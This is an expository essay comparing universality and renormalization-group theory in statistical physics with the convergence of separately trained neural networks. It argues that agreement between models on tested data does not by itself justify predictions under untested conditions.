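# Universality in physics as a model for convergence in machine learning, and where the analogy fails

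## From agreement between models to prediction beyond their training data

In statistical physics, universality means that systems with different microscopic details share the same large-scale behaviour. The standard example is that fluids and magnets lose their internal order according to the same power law near a critical temperature. Machine learning researchers have observed that separately trained neural networks also come to resemble one another, and some of them call this universality too. The comparison matters in practice because people can test only some of the networks they train, under a limited range of conditions, whereas a physicist who knows what kind of transition a fluid undergoes can make an exact prediction about it before anyone has measured it.

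### One exponent for fluids and magnets

Carbon dioxide in a sealed vessel can exist as a liquid with vapour above it. As the vessel warms, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until the two become indistinguishable at a particular temperature and pressure called the critical point. Andrews discovered this point in the nineteenth century. Thirty years later, Pierre Curie discovered the transition at which heated iron loses its magnetism, and noticed how similar the two phenomena were. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2002), a review of the field, begins with these two discoveries.

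Physicists describe both cases with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and not on the other. For a fluid it is the difference between the liquid's density and the gas's; for a magnet it is the magnetisation, the net alignment of the atoms' magnetic moments. The comparison works best with uniaxial magnets, in which the moments line up one way or the opposite way along a single axis of the crystal. (In many real ones neighbouring moments prefer to oppose each other, and the order parameter is then the strength of the alternating pattern.) Just below the critical temperature Tc the order parameter m shrinks as

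m ∝ (Tc − T)^β

The power β is a critical exponent, the power with which a quantity vanishes or diverges as a system approaches its critical point. It is about 0.326 for both fluids and uniaxial magnets.

Mean-field theory, which replaces the many separate influences on a particle with their average, gives an exponent of 1/2 instead of 0.326. If the temperature rises from one per cent below Tc to a hundredth of a per cent below, the order parameter falls to a tenth of its former value with an exponent of 1/2, but keeps more than a fifth of it with 0.326.

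Van der Waals's equation for fluids is a mean-field theory, and a short calculation shows where its 1/2 comes from. Measure pressure, density and temperature as fractions of their values at the critical point, so that the equation takes the same form for every fluid. Write the density as 1 + δ and the temperature as 1 + t, with t negative below Tc. Close to the critical point the pressure is then, apart from smaller terms,

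p = 1 + 4t + 6tδ + (3/2)δ³

Coexisting liquid and gas have the same pressure, and their densities lie almost equally far above and below the critical density. The pressures at +δ and −δ match only if 6tδ + (3/2)δ³ = 0, which gives δ = 2√(−t). The density difference therefore grows as the square root of the distance below Tc. Landau's more general theory, which also covers magnets, gives the same square-root growth.

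Real fluids do not follow it. Verschaffelt had already stressed the misfit in early measurements, according to the history in *Theories of Matter* (2010), but the better-known comparison is the one that E. A. Guggenheim published in 1945. Guggenheim took data for seven fluids (the history's count) along the line where liquid and gas coexist, and fitted them with β = 1/3. A lecture note, *Law of corresponding states*, gives the resulting formula:

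(liquid density − gas density) / critical density ≈ (7/2)(1 − T/Tc)^(1/3)

At one per cent below Tc, this gives a difference of about 0.75 of the critical density, while van der Waals's equation gives 0.40. Guggenheim discarded van der Waals's equation but kept the principle of corresponding states, which says that fluids obey the same relations when each is measured in units of its own critical values. He did not conclude that anything special happens near the critical point.

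Later evidence covers a much wider range of systems than these seven fluids. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* (Blöte, Luijten and Heringa, 1995) collects measurements published after 1980 on fluids, mixtures, magnets and solutions of soap-like molecules. Some of its entries for β follow, with the uncertainty in the last digits in brackets.

| Substance | Kind of transition | Measured β |
|---|---|---|
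| Carbon dioxide | liquid–gas | 0.324(2) |
| Ethane | liquid–gas | 0.327(2) |
| Hydrogen | liquid–gas | 0.326(3) |
| Isobutyric acid and water | mixing of two liquids | 0.326(3) |
| Iron fluoride | uniaxial magnet | 0.325(2) |
| Dysprosium aluminium garnet | uniaxial magnet | 0.33(1) |
| Caesium | liquid–gas | 0.355(10) |
| Manganese chloride | uniaxial magnet | 0.297(3) |

The last two rows do not fit, and neither do some others in the collection. One group reported mean-field exponents for sulphur hexafluoride, but other experimenters had found the usual values for the same gas, so that discrepancy probably comes from an experiment or its analysis rather than from the substance. Blöte and colleagues find it hard to say in general where the discrepancies come from, though in some cases the experimenters had left known corrections out of their analysis. Another compilation, in *Improved high-temperature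 expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*, similarly shows substantial agreement with small discrepancies, and the measurements are less precise than the theory.

That theory rests on the Ising model, a regular grid of sites, each with a "spin" of +1 or −1, in which neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. The model is a simplified uniaxial magnet, but it also represents a very crude fluid if the +1 sites are treated as occupied and the −1 sites as empty. Pelissetto and Vicari tabulate estimates of its β, which cluster around 0.3265. They hold that the model still gives exact predictions for the critical behaviour of real fluids, and of every other system whose order parameter is a single number and whose forces are effectively short-range.

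Computer simulation allows a more controlled test than the laboratory because the experimenter can change one microscopic detail at a time. Blöte and colleagues simulated the basic three-dimensional Ising model, a version in which more distant spins also interact, and a version in which a spin may take the value 0. The critical point changed between models, with the critical strength of the nearest-neighbour coupling, relative to temperature, equal to 0.222 in the basic model, 0.128 in the second and 0.393 in the third. The exponent that governs the effect of a magnetic field was 2.4813, 2.4810 and 2.4817, equal within the errors of about 0.001. They combined the results to obtain β = 0.3267(10).

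The explanation is the renormalization group, a procedure of repeated coarse-graining under which most microscopic differences between such systems shrink away.

### Networks, training and tests

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) built from a long chain of simple operations. The input x might be an X-ray image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and the output a probability that the patient has pneumonia. The numbers θ are the network's weights, which are learned in training and determine what the network computes. There may be billions of them. The network's architecture is the fixed layout of its operations.

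Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a learning system by its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule. The task takes the form of an objective L(θ), a number that measures how well the network does on its training examples; in the usual convention lower is better. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step downhill,

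θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Two runs of the same program differ if they start from different random weights or meet the examples in a different order. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices. What comes out of a run, architecture and learned weights together, is a model.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. Suppose that all the X-rays come from adults at one hospital. To find out whether the model has learned more than the particular images it saw, its makers set aside some of that hospital's images before training and test the model on them afterwards. This held-out test estimates the model's error rate on further images of the same sort, and the estimate is good if there are enough test images. Inputs or conditions are out of distribution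 when the training distribution covers them very thinly or not at all. Images from another hospital with different scanners, or images of children, are examples, and the held-out score carries no statistical guarantee about them.

Two separately trained models usually have quite different weights, partly because swapping two internal units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. People therefore compare properties that such swaps leave unchanged. The simplest is the output, measured as the fraction of inputs on which both models give the same answer. A second comparison uses representations, the patterns of internal activations that each network assigns to its inputs. Two models are alike in this sense if the X-rays that lie close together in one network's representation also lie close together in the other's, though there are several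 ways to measure this similarity and they do not always agree. A third comparison uses summary behaviour, such as the rate at which the error falls as the training set grows. Each result is established only for the inputs or settings tested, so two models that give the same answer on 99 per cent of one hospital's X-rays may agree less often on another's.

### The inference from physics

Simon and colleagues draw the parallel with physics openly. In a table that pairs ideas from deep learning with ideas from physics, they set common representations across models beside critical phenomena and renormalization-group flow. Their use of it is fairly restrained. Universal behaviours, in their account, help to show which phenomena call for explanation, and they expect any theory of learning to have a limited range of validity, which its users should be taught along with the theory. A bolder line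 of thought starts from the same parallel:

1. Networks that differ in detail agree on large-scale properties.
2. In physics, such agreement shows that the details do not matter.
3. Where details do not matter, one can predict behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested.
4. So what people learn from tested models holds for untested models and untested conditions.

Physics offers real support for this kind of reasoning. A grid of plus and minus ones gives the right critical exponent for ethane because ethane's chemistry does not affect the exponent. If the choice of seed and architecture likewise did not affect a network's behaviour, the findings of a careful study of a few models would hold for all of them. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of deep learning will one day give rigorous foundations to work on AI safety, where knowledge that carries over from one model to the next would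 be very useful.

The first premise has to be tested by measurement, and the result may well depend on which property one measures. The second overstates what agreement alone shows, even in physics. Guggenheim reported the agreement among seven fluids in 1945, long before Kenneth Wilson's work on the renormalization group explained it. In the meantime, one could have explained it more simply by supposing that the fluids' molecules attract and repel one another in much the same way. In that case the details matter a great deal and just happen to be similar. Agreement between fluids and magnets is much harder to explain this way, because a density and a magnetisation have no such ingredient in common. The renormalization group explains which details stop mattering and why. Networks trained on the same images for the same objective seem more like the seven fluids than like a fluid and a magnet.

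### Prediction across systems and prediction across conditions

The third premise, and therefore the conclusion, is ambiguous because "untested" can refer to a system or to the conditions in which it operates. P denotes the conditions of the test, here a distribution of inputs, and Q denotes some other conditions.

| | Conditions P (tested) | Conditions Q (untested) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (tested) | measured | prediction across conditions |
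| Model B (untested) | prediction across systems | both at once |

Critical exponents are the model case of prediction across systems. A physicist who has measured β for carbon dioxide can predict it for hydrogen or iron fluoride, provided that each substance is close to its own critical point. In the sense that matters here, this proviso keeps the conditions the same. The shared exponent is not enough to predict across conditions, such as from carbon dioxide near its critical point to carbon dioxide twenty per cent below it, because the particulars of each substance matter again farther from that point. Pelissetto and Vicari say that the correspondence between fluids and magnets holds only in a neighbourhood of the critical point. A physicist can extrapolate with some confidence towards the critical temperature, Tc, because the power law becomes more accurate as the temperature approaches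 it. Measurements within a tenth of a per cent of Tc are therefore a fair guide to what happens within a hundredth.

For networks too, one of the two predictions can succeed while the other fails. Suppose that A and B give the same answer on every X-ray except those of one rare kind, on which they always differ, and that this kind makes up one per cent of P. A held-out comparison finds 99 per cent agreement, which is a sound basis for predicting B's answers from A's on further images from P. If the same kind makes up half of Q, agreement there is only 50 per cent, although neither model has changed and the first measurement was correct. Testing more images from P would only have made the 99 per cent estimate more precise. Training a hundred models instead of two would not help much either. If all hundred agreed on P, we would have more reason to expect the next one to agree with them there,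 but the evidence would still concern only P.

Getting from P to Q requires a reason to think that the feature that stayed the same across models will also stay the same when the inputs change. In physics, that reason comes with a measure of how far one has moved from the critical point. The measure is a single number, (Tc − T)/Tc, which can be found with a thermometer, and physicists know roughly, from theory and experiment, how small it has to be. There is no agreed equivalent for networks. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and activation of a network and inspect every training example, but that no one has yet found a simple way to characterise data distributions. A hospital that buys the X-ray model can check how often it was right on the maker's images, but will usually have no measure of how far its own patients' images differ from them.

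## How the renormalization group makes microscopic detail irrelevant

A small sample of a liquid is enough to find its density or its energy per unit volume. Wilson and Kogut (1974), in *The Renormalization Group and the ε Expansion*, estimate that a thousand atoms would give roughly the same answer as 10²³. The minimum sample size depends on the correlation length ξ, the distance over which fluctuations are correlated. In favourable cases ξ is only one or two atomic spacings, but it grows without limit as the liquid approaches a critical point. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, Wilson (1982) describes water near its critical point, where drops of liquid and bubbles of steam of every size, from atomic to visible, mix together and scatter so much light that the fluid turns milky.

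No small sample then represents the whole. Averaging over atomic fluctuations is enough to derive the equations of ordinary fluid flow, but here it leaves larger fluctuations that matter just as much. Wilson's strategy was to average over the smallest fluctuations first, work out how this changes the description of the larger ones, and repeat at each larger scale until no fluctuations are left.

### From block spins to a flow of couplings

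Leo Kadanoff supplied the picture in 1966. Take the Ising model, divide its grid into cubes of 2 × 2 × 2 spins, and let one "block spin" of +1 or −1 stand for each cube. Then shrink all distances by half, so that the grid of blocks has the same spacing as the original grid. Kadanoff supposed that the block spins would interact just as the original spins had, only at a different effective temperature and in a different magnetic field. If t is the distance from the critical temperature, (T − Tc)/Tc, and h is the magnetic field, then blocks b spins wide would have

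t′ = b^λ₁ t and h′ = b^λ₂ h

with two unknown numbers λ₁ and λ₂. Every critical exponent follows from these two.

Michael Fisher goes through Kadanoff's argument in *Renormalization group theory* (1998). One gap is that the argument allows λ₁ and λ₂ to differ from one material to the next, so it doesn't explain why fluids and magnets agree. Another is that two neighbouring cubes meet along a whole face of fluctuating spins, and a single number cannot in general summarise how one face affects the other. Wilson and Kogut say that Kadanoff had no justification at all for assuming that it could, though they value his picture as something to work towards.

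Wilson got past this by allowing the coarse-grained description to contain every interaction the calculation produces. A magnet's spins have a given arrangement with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the arrangement's energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. One can write −E/kT as a sum of terms, each a product of some spins multiplied by a strength called a coupling.

1. Choose a scale factor b, and decide which variables to keep and which finer ones to remove.
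2. Add up the probabilities over all values of the variables to be removed. This leaves a probability for each arrangement of those kept.
3. Divide all distances by b, and if necessary rescale the size of the variables too.
4. Take the logarithm of the new probabilities and read off the new couplings.
5. Repeat with the new couplings as the starting point.

The second step loses no information about the large scale, because summing over the remaining variables afterward gives the same total as summing over all the original variables at once.

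A one-dimensional chain of Ising spins shows how this works. Let K be the coupling between neighbours, and remove every second spin. A removed spin s₂ sits between s₁ and s₃, and summing exp(Ks₁s₂ + Ks₂s₃) over s₂ = ±1 gives 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)). This has one value if s₁ and s₃ agree and another if they differ, so it equals a constant times exp(K′s₁s₃), with

K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K)

If K starts at 1, successive steps reduce it to 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. Any finite starting value shrinks towards zero, where the spins are independent. The chain therefore has no magnetic order at any temperature above absolute zero, however strongly its neighbouring spins interact.

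In two dimensions, the calculation gets harder from the first step. Suppose we remove alternate spins from a square grid, like the black squares of a chessboard. Summing over each removed spin links its four neighbours. If the original coupling has its critical value of 0.441, the remaining spins have a coupling of 0.275 between nearest neighbours, 0.137 between next-nearest neighbours, and −0.036 for groups of four. The next step produces interactions over longer distances and among larger groups. Fisher notes that every even-sized set of spins eventually has its own coupling.

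This would be hopeless if all the couplings mattered equally. Wilson guessed that they could be ranked by importance, with those between close neighbours first. He tested this guess on this two-dimensional model by keeping 418 couplings in a large computation. The results were very accurate, and the shortest-range couplings were the most important.

### The central limit theorem as the simplest case

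The central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent random numbers tend towards a bell curve, is also a result about coarse-graining, and here the calculation is exact. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, sets it out in the same terms as a magnet. Picture independent random numbers, all with the same distribution, placed along a line. Pair them off and replace each pair by

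X′ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2

Adding each pair of numbers discards their individual values, and dividing the sum by √2 keeps the spread constant. After ten steps, each number combines 1,024 of the original ones.

To follow what happens to the distribution, we can use its cumulants κₙ. These are the coefficients in the expansion

ln E[e^(sX)] = κ₁s + κ₂s²/2! + κ₃s³/3! + κ₄s⁴/4! + …

where E means the average. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve's. For independent variables the averages multiply, so their logarithms add, and adding two copies doubles every cumulant. Dividing a variable by √2 divides its n-th cumulant by 2^(n/2). One step therefore gives

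κₙ′ = 2^(1 − n/2) κₙ

The usual measures of shape are skewness, κ₃/κ₂^(3/2), and excess kurtosis, κ₄/κ₂². Since the variance, κ₂, does not change, they are proportional to the third and fourth cumulants, κ₃ and κ₄.

| Quantity | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | √2 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness | 1/√2 | 1/32 |
| Excess kurtosis | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |

Coin tosses scored as +1 and −1 have zero skewness and an excess kurtosis of −2. The waiting times between clicks of a Geiger counter, minus their average, have a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. After ten steps from these starting points, the coin's excess kurtosis is −0.002, while the waiting times have a skewness of 0.06 and an excess kurtosis of 0.006. Both distributions are now close to Gaussian, the bell curve for which every cumulant beyond the second is zero. A Gaussian with zero mean is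 a fixed point because the step leaves it unchanged.

Skewness and kurtosis are irrelevant directions here because they shrink. The mean is relevant because it grows. A mean of 0.01 becomes 0.32 after ten steps and about 10 after twenty, so only a distribution whose mean is exactly zero reaches the fixed point. Subtracting the mean corresponds to tuning a magnet to its critical temperature. The variance stays constant, so physicists call it marginal, and there is a family of Gaussian fixed points, one for each variance.

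None of this applies if the variance is infinite. The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), resembles a bell curve in the middle, but its tails fall off so slowly that its variance is infinite. The sum of two independent Cauchy variables is a Cauchy variable twice as wide. Dividing the sum by √2 still leaves it wider by a factor of √2 at every step, or 32 times wider after ten, and it never becomes Gaussian. Dividing by 2 instead keeps the width the same, so the Cauchy distribution is a fixed point. More generally, if the density falls off as 1/|x|^(1 + α), with α between 0 and 2, the right divisor is 2^(1/α) and the limit is one of the Lévy stable distributions, so α is a detail of the original variables that survives any amount of averaging. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, obtained these distributions as fixed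 points by varying the divisor, and studied which starting distributions flow to each.

The limiting distribution depends on the operation as well as the variables. In *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, Amir (2019) applies nearly the same non-rigorous argument to the largest of many independent variables instead of their sum. The possible limits are then three other families, the Gumbel, Weibull and Fréchet distributions. A record of daily rainfall can therefore belong to one class when a hydrologist adds up the days and to a different one when she takes only the wettest day.

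Spins in a magnet are not independent, and Jona-Lasinio shows the effect of this in an artificial magnet, a hierarchical model in which spins interact in pairs, the pairs interact in pairs, and so on. If single spins have a Gaussian distribution of variance 1, one can calculate the variance of the rescaled block sum exactly. For large blocks it tends to T/(T − Tc), which is 2 at twice the critical temperature and 101 at one per cent above it. Away from Tc, the central limit theorem therefore still holds, with a larger variance. At Tc the variance becomes infinite, and one has to divide the sum by more than √2 each time the block doubles to get a sensible limit. Depending on how fast the interactions weaken with distance, the new limit may be another Gaussian or something else. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) likewise describes a critical point as a place where a different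 limit theorem applies.

### Fixed points and exponents in the Ising model

If we use a magnet's couplings as coordinates, each possible magnet is a point in a space with many dimensions. Each round of coarse-graining moves it to another point, and the path it follows is called its flow. The flow near a fixed point determines the critical exponents, which are easiest to calculate when there is only one coupling.

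Liu (2024), in *How to do Renormalization*, an online essay, gives an example of this kind. Colour each site of a triangular grid black with probability p, independently of the others, and ask how large the connected black clusters are. Now group the sites into triangles of three and give each triangle its majority colour. The probability that a triangle is black is

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A grid with p = 0.5 stays at 0.5. One with p = 0.51 goes to 0.515, then 0.522, then 0.534, and eventually to 1, while any start below 0.5 goes to 0. Close to the fixed point each step multiplies the deviation from 0.5 by 3/2, and each step also makes the spacing of the grid √3 times longer. A grid that starts at a distance δ from 0.5 takes j steps to reach some noticeable deviation, where δ(3/2)^j is constant. By then lengths have grown by a factor of (√3)^j, so the typical size of clusters is proportional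 to δ^(−ν), with

ν = ln √3 / ln(3/2) ≈ 1.355

The accepted value is 4/3. The small error arises because a triangle's majority colour only roughly indicates whether its black sites connect with those in neighbouring triangles.

With many couplings, the factor 3/2 becomes a matrix. Close to a fixed point, each step turns a small change in the couplings into another small change that depends linearly on the first. Along the matrix's eigenvectors, the change is multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue. If lengths grow by a factor of b at each step, the eigenvalue has the form b^λ. A direction is relevant if λ is positive and irrelevant if λ is negative. The fixed point that governs the Ising model has only two relevant directions, which correspond to Kadanoff's t and h.

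The exponents now follow. Coarse-grain a magnet until t has grown to about 1, which happens when lengths have increased by a factor L = t^(−1/λ₁). The magnet is by then far from critical, and its correlation length is about one spacing of the coarse grid. In the original units it was therefore

ξ ∝ t^(−ν), with ν = 1/λ₁

For the magnetisation, one needs the free energy per site f, from which the magnetisation follows as the rate of change with h. A block of width L contains L^d sites in d dimensions, so f(t, h) = L^(−d) f(L^λ₁ t, L^λ₂ h). Differentiating with respect to h, setting h = 0 and putting in the same L just below Tc gives

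m ∝ (Tc − T)^β, with β = (d − λ₂)/λ₁

The simulations by Blöte and colleagues gave a value of about 2.4813 in three dimensions for λ₂, the exponent that governs the effect of a magnetic field. With the accepted value of ν, about 0.630, this gives β = (3 − 2.4813) × 0.630 ≈ 0.327, the same as in hydrogen and carbon dioxide.

A simplified calculation in Wilson's lecture shows the irrelevant directions at work. Landau's theory describes a magnet by a smooth magnetisation M(x), with an energy made up of a term RM², a term UM⁴ and a term that penalises rapid variation in space. Wilson averaged over fluctuations one wavelength at a time and found how R and U change with the length scale L. Measured in units of L, they become two pure numbers r and u. With ε = 4 − d, his equations are equivalent to

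du/d(ln L) = εu − 9u²

dr/d(ln L) = 2r + 3u − 3ur

In three dimensions ε = 1, and u stops changing when it reaches 1/9. Suppose one material starts with u = 0.5 and another with u = 0.05. When the length scale has grown by a factor of ten, the values are 0.120 and 0.099. At a factor of a hundred they are 0.112 and 0.110, so the atomic difference between the two materials has almost disappeared.

By contrast, the deviation of r grows close to the fixed point as L^(2 − ε/3), or about 46-fold for every factor of ten in length. This is the temperature direction, and only a system exactly at its critical temperature does not move away from the fixed point along it. This growth rate gives ν = 1/(2 − ε/3) = 0.6, compared with 0.5 in Landau's theory and an accepted value of 0.63. Wilson makes drastic simplifications, and the result is exact only to first order in ε, but it shows how a number like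 0.63 can come out of the calculation without anyone putting it in.

Systems form a universality class if they flow to the same fixed point once an experimenter has tuned away their relevant directions. The encyclopaedia article *Critical Phenomena* defines the class as the fixed point's basin of attraction. Because there may be several fixed points, critical behaviour is independent of the starting interactions only within each basin. Wilson and Kogut therefore describe their version of universality as less bold than earlier ones.

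### Why dimension, symmetry and range decide the class

Two magnets can differ in thousands of ways, but only a few of these differences survive coarse-graining. The dimension of space, d, is one of them because blocking cannot turn a film into a solid. It enters the flow through ε = 4 − d. Above four dimensions ε is negative, so u shrinks to zero and Landau's square-root law is correct. Below four, u settles at a nonzero value and the exponents change. In the one-dimensional chain, the only fixed point at a temperature above zero is the one with no interaction between spins.

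Symmetry survives for a similar reason. If reversing every spin leaves the energy of a magnet unchanged, then reversing every block spin leaves the new energy unchanged too, so couplings among odd numbers of spins never appear. The important property of the symmetry is the number of components N in the order parameter. A magnet has N = 1 if its moments can point only up or down, N = 2 if they can point anywhere in a plane, and N = 3 if they can point in any direction in space. A fluid also has N = 1, since its order parameter is a single density difference. But it has no exact symmetry between liquid and gas to keep h at zero, so an experimenter has to tune the pressure as well as the temperature to reach its critical point.

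The range of the forces matters because a force that falls off slowly enough keeps its strength as the blocks grow. According to Fisher, a force in d dimensions is short-range if its interaction energy decays faster than 1/r^(d + 2), which is 1/r⁵ in three dimensions. The attraction between ordinary molecules decays as 1/r⁶, so it is short-range. The direct magnetic interaction between two atomic moments is long-range because it decays as 1/r³, although in many magnets it is too weak to make a visible difference.

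Fisher displays a formula of Wilson's in which one can see that little else is left. It concerns the exponent η, which describes how correlations die away with distance r at the critical point, as 1/r^(d − 2 + η). For short-range forces,

η ≈ [(N + 2)/(2(N + 8)²)] ε² {1 + [6(3N + 14)/(N + 8)² − ¼] ε}

The right side depends only on N and the dimension, not on the lattice, chemical element or interaction strength. In three dimensions with N = 1, the formula gives η = 0.037. The simulations by Blöte and colleagues give the same value through the relation η = d + 2 − 2λ₂.

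### What universality requires

Physicists can use this argument because critical systems meet a number of conditions, and some of them fail more easily than one might think.

1. There has to be a defined scale and a rule for coarse-graining. In a magnet the scale is distance and the rule groups neighbours into blocks. The choice of rule takes skill. Fisher calls it more an art than a science, and advises removing first the variables that matter least for the phenomenon in question. Simply deleting spins, as in the chessboard example, usually works badly as a basis for calculation.

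2. The interactions have to stay local enough to control. Wilson and Kogut hope that after each step the range of the interactions is about the new spacing. If it jumped straight to the correlation length, they write, the result would be "disastrous", because each step would be as hard as the whole problem. In practice a few couplings have to dominate, with the rest small enough to treat as corrections. Some rules do not yield well-behaved couplings for the block spins at all, and *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space* (2026) shows by its title that theorists are still working on the problem.

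3. The flow has to reach a fixed point. It could instead go round in a cycle or wander chaotically, as Wilson and Kogut point out. Wilson adds that for some rules even a system at its critical point never reaches a fixed point, and that a crude approximation can show one where the full calculation has none. The appearance of a fixed point in a simplified model is therefore weak evidence that the real system has one.

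4. There have to be few relevant directions. An experimenter can reach the Ising fixed point by adjusting a temperature and a pressure. If there were fifty relevant directions, she would need to set fifty quantities precisely, and two materials with different chemistry would hardly ever show the same behaviour.

5. There has to be an independent way to tell which class a system belongs to. A crystallographer can establish that a solid magnet has a single easy axis and short-range forces without measuring any exponent, and can then predict that β will be about 0.326. If the only sign of membership were that the exponents agree, the class could not explain the agreement or predict the next case.

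6. The quantity of interest has to be one that the fixed point determines. The exponents are, because they depend only on the eigenvalues there. The critical temperature is not, because it depends on where in the space of couplings a material starts.

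## What universality leaves unpredicted in physics

Even where the renormalization group works perfectly, it fixes only some of what happens near a critical point. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide share a critical exponent, but their critical temperatures are 33 and 304 kelvin, and nobody can work out either temperature from the exponent. The exponents can also mislead someone who uses them outside the range where they apply.

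### Amplitudes and corrections

Just below the critical point, the order parameter is B|t|^β, where t is the reduced temperature (T − Tc)/Tc. The factor B, called an amplitude, differs between materials even within a universality class. The 7/2 in Guggenheim's formula is an amplitude, and the renormalization group gives no reason to expect the same number in fluids whose molecules attract one another differently.

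Some combinations of amplitudes are still universal. A magnet's susceptibility χ is the magnetisation that a weak magnetic field produces, divided by the field. It grows as C₊t^(−γ) as the magnet cools towards Tc and as C₋|t|^(−γ) as it warms towards Tc. Both amplitudes depend on the material, but the ratio C₊/C₋ does not. This ratio is 2 in Landau's theory, and its accepted value for three-dimensional systems in the Ising class is between 4.7 and 4.8. Pelissetto and Vicari list about two dozen such ratios. One of them, B²f³/C₊, contains the amplitude f of the correlation length, so physicists can predict the size of the correlated regions from measurements of B and C₊.

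How magnetisation depends on temperature and field together is also universal, up to a choice of units. In a plot of M/|t|^β against h/|t|^(β + γ), measurements at many temperatures fall on one curve above Tc and another below it. Rescaling each axis by a material-specific constant makes the curves of every magnet in the class coincide. These two constants must be measured or calculated for each material.

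All of this holds exactly only in the limit t → 0. A little further away the order parameter is

m = B|t|^β (1 + c|t|^Δ + …)

where Δ, about 0.52 for the Ising class, is universal and c is not. If c happens to be 1, the correction is 9 per cent at one per cent below Tc, and under 1 per cent at a hundredth of that distance. An experimenter who fitted a pure power law to data around t = −0.01 would then report β as 0.37 instead of 0.326. Fluids also have corrections that magnets lack, because they have no exact symmetry between liquid and gas. The exponent is therefore common to the whole class, but the range of temperatures in which one can rely on it varies with the material.

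### Irrelevant variables that still matter

Physicists calculate exponents by setting the irrelevant variables to zero once coarse-graining has made them small. According to Pelissetto and Vicari, this step requires the part of the free energy responsible for the critical behaviour to stay finite and nonzero when those variables vanish. A variable that violates this condition is called dangerously irrelevant.

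The standard example is the coupling U in Landau's energy RM² + UM⁴, in more than four dimensions. Below the critical temperature R is negative, and the energy is lowest at M² = −R/(2U). If U were zero, nothing would limit the magnetisation. In five dimensions u, the rescaled version of U, shrinks in proportion to 1/L, so it is irrelevant and one might simply drop it. The two relevant exponents at this fixed point are λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 7/2, and the usual formula gives

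β = (d − λ₂)/λ₁ = (5 − 7/2)/2 = 3/4

The correct value is 1/2. The mistake shows up when we coarse-grain until t has grown to about 1, which happens at L = |t|^(−1/2). By then u has fallen to |t|^(1/2) times its initial value. Since the magnetisation is proportional to 1/√u, it picks up a factor of |t|^(−1/4), and the exponent is therefore 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

Something similar happens in real, three-dimensional magnets. Take a magnet whose moments lie in a plane, in a crystal that slightly favours four directions in that plane. Calabrese and Parruccini's *Harmonic crossover exponents in O(n) models with the pseudo-epsilon expansion approach* gives the exponent λ for this preference as about −0.10. The preference is irrelevant, but only just, since a tenfold increase in length weakens it by about a fifth. It does not change the exponents measured on approaching Tc from above. Below Tc, however,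 a magnet without the preference could turn all its moments together without any change in energy, so its susceptibility would be infinite at every temperature. With the preference, turning the moments takes energy, and the susceptibility is finite. The preference also determines which way the magnetisation points.

### First-order transitions

In the transitions described so far, the order parameter goes smoothly to zero and the correlation length grows without limit. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. Water at atmospheric pressure boils into steam about 1,600 times less dense, and the correlation length in both phases is only a few molecular spacings. Once the coarse-graining blocks are larger than that, no correlated fluctuations remain to average over. This happens after too few steps to erase the differences between water and alcohol, so the density jump and the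 latent heat depend on the substance.

According to Trouton's rule, the heat needed to boil a mole of liquid, divided by the boiling temperature, is about 85 to 90 joules per kelvin for many liquids. For water, whose molecules form hydrogen bonds, it is 109. Like the principle of corresponding states, this rough rule works to the extent that the molecules of different liquids are alike.

The same substance can have both first-order and continuous transitions. Between about 5 atmospheres, below which it has no stable liquid phase, and its critical pressure, carbon dioxide boils with a jump in density. The jump shrinks to zero at the critical point. Pelissetto and Vicari point out that the form of a magnet's energy function determines whether its transition is continuous or first-order, so the right symmetry and dimension don't guarantee a continuous transition. If the jump is small, the correlation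 length can reach hundreds of lattice spacings before it stops growing, and until then the transition looks continuous.

### A magnet that changes class

Suppose a magnet's moments can point in any direction in space, but its crystal slightly favours one axis. Let g be the strength of this preference, called an easy-axis anisotropy, relative to the coupling between neighbouring moments. The magnet belongs to the Heisenberg class (N = 3) when g = 0, but any positive g puts it in the Ising class close enough to its critical temperature. This is because the favoured component of the moments becomes critical first as the magnet cools, while the others are still only weakly correlated, as *Fractal dimension of critical curves in the O(n)-symmetric φ^4-model and crossover exponent* (2019) describes.

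The change from one behaviour to the other is a crossover, and its position follows from two growth rates. Near the Heisenberg fixed point, t grows as L^1.405 and g as L^1.790, according to the scaling dimensions that Chester, Landry and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping Heisenberg Magnets and their Cubic Instability*, calculated. The crossover exponent φ is the ratio of the two,

φ = 1.790/1.405 ≈ 1.274

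Calabrese and Parruccini obtained 1.272(2) by a different method, and an earlier calculation by Calabrese, Pelissetto and Vicari, in *Critical structure factors of bilinear fields in O(N)-vector models*, gave 1.271(21). The anisotropy enters the critical part of the free energy only through the combination g|t|^(−φ), which is the strength g has reached by the time coarse-graining has brought t up to 1. Ising behaviour sets in when this is about 1, and so at a reduced temperature of order

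t* = g^(1/φ)

For g = 0.001, t* is 0.0044.

| Reduced temperature t | g t^(−φ) for g = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 0.0044 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 6.6 |
| 0.0001 | 125 |

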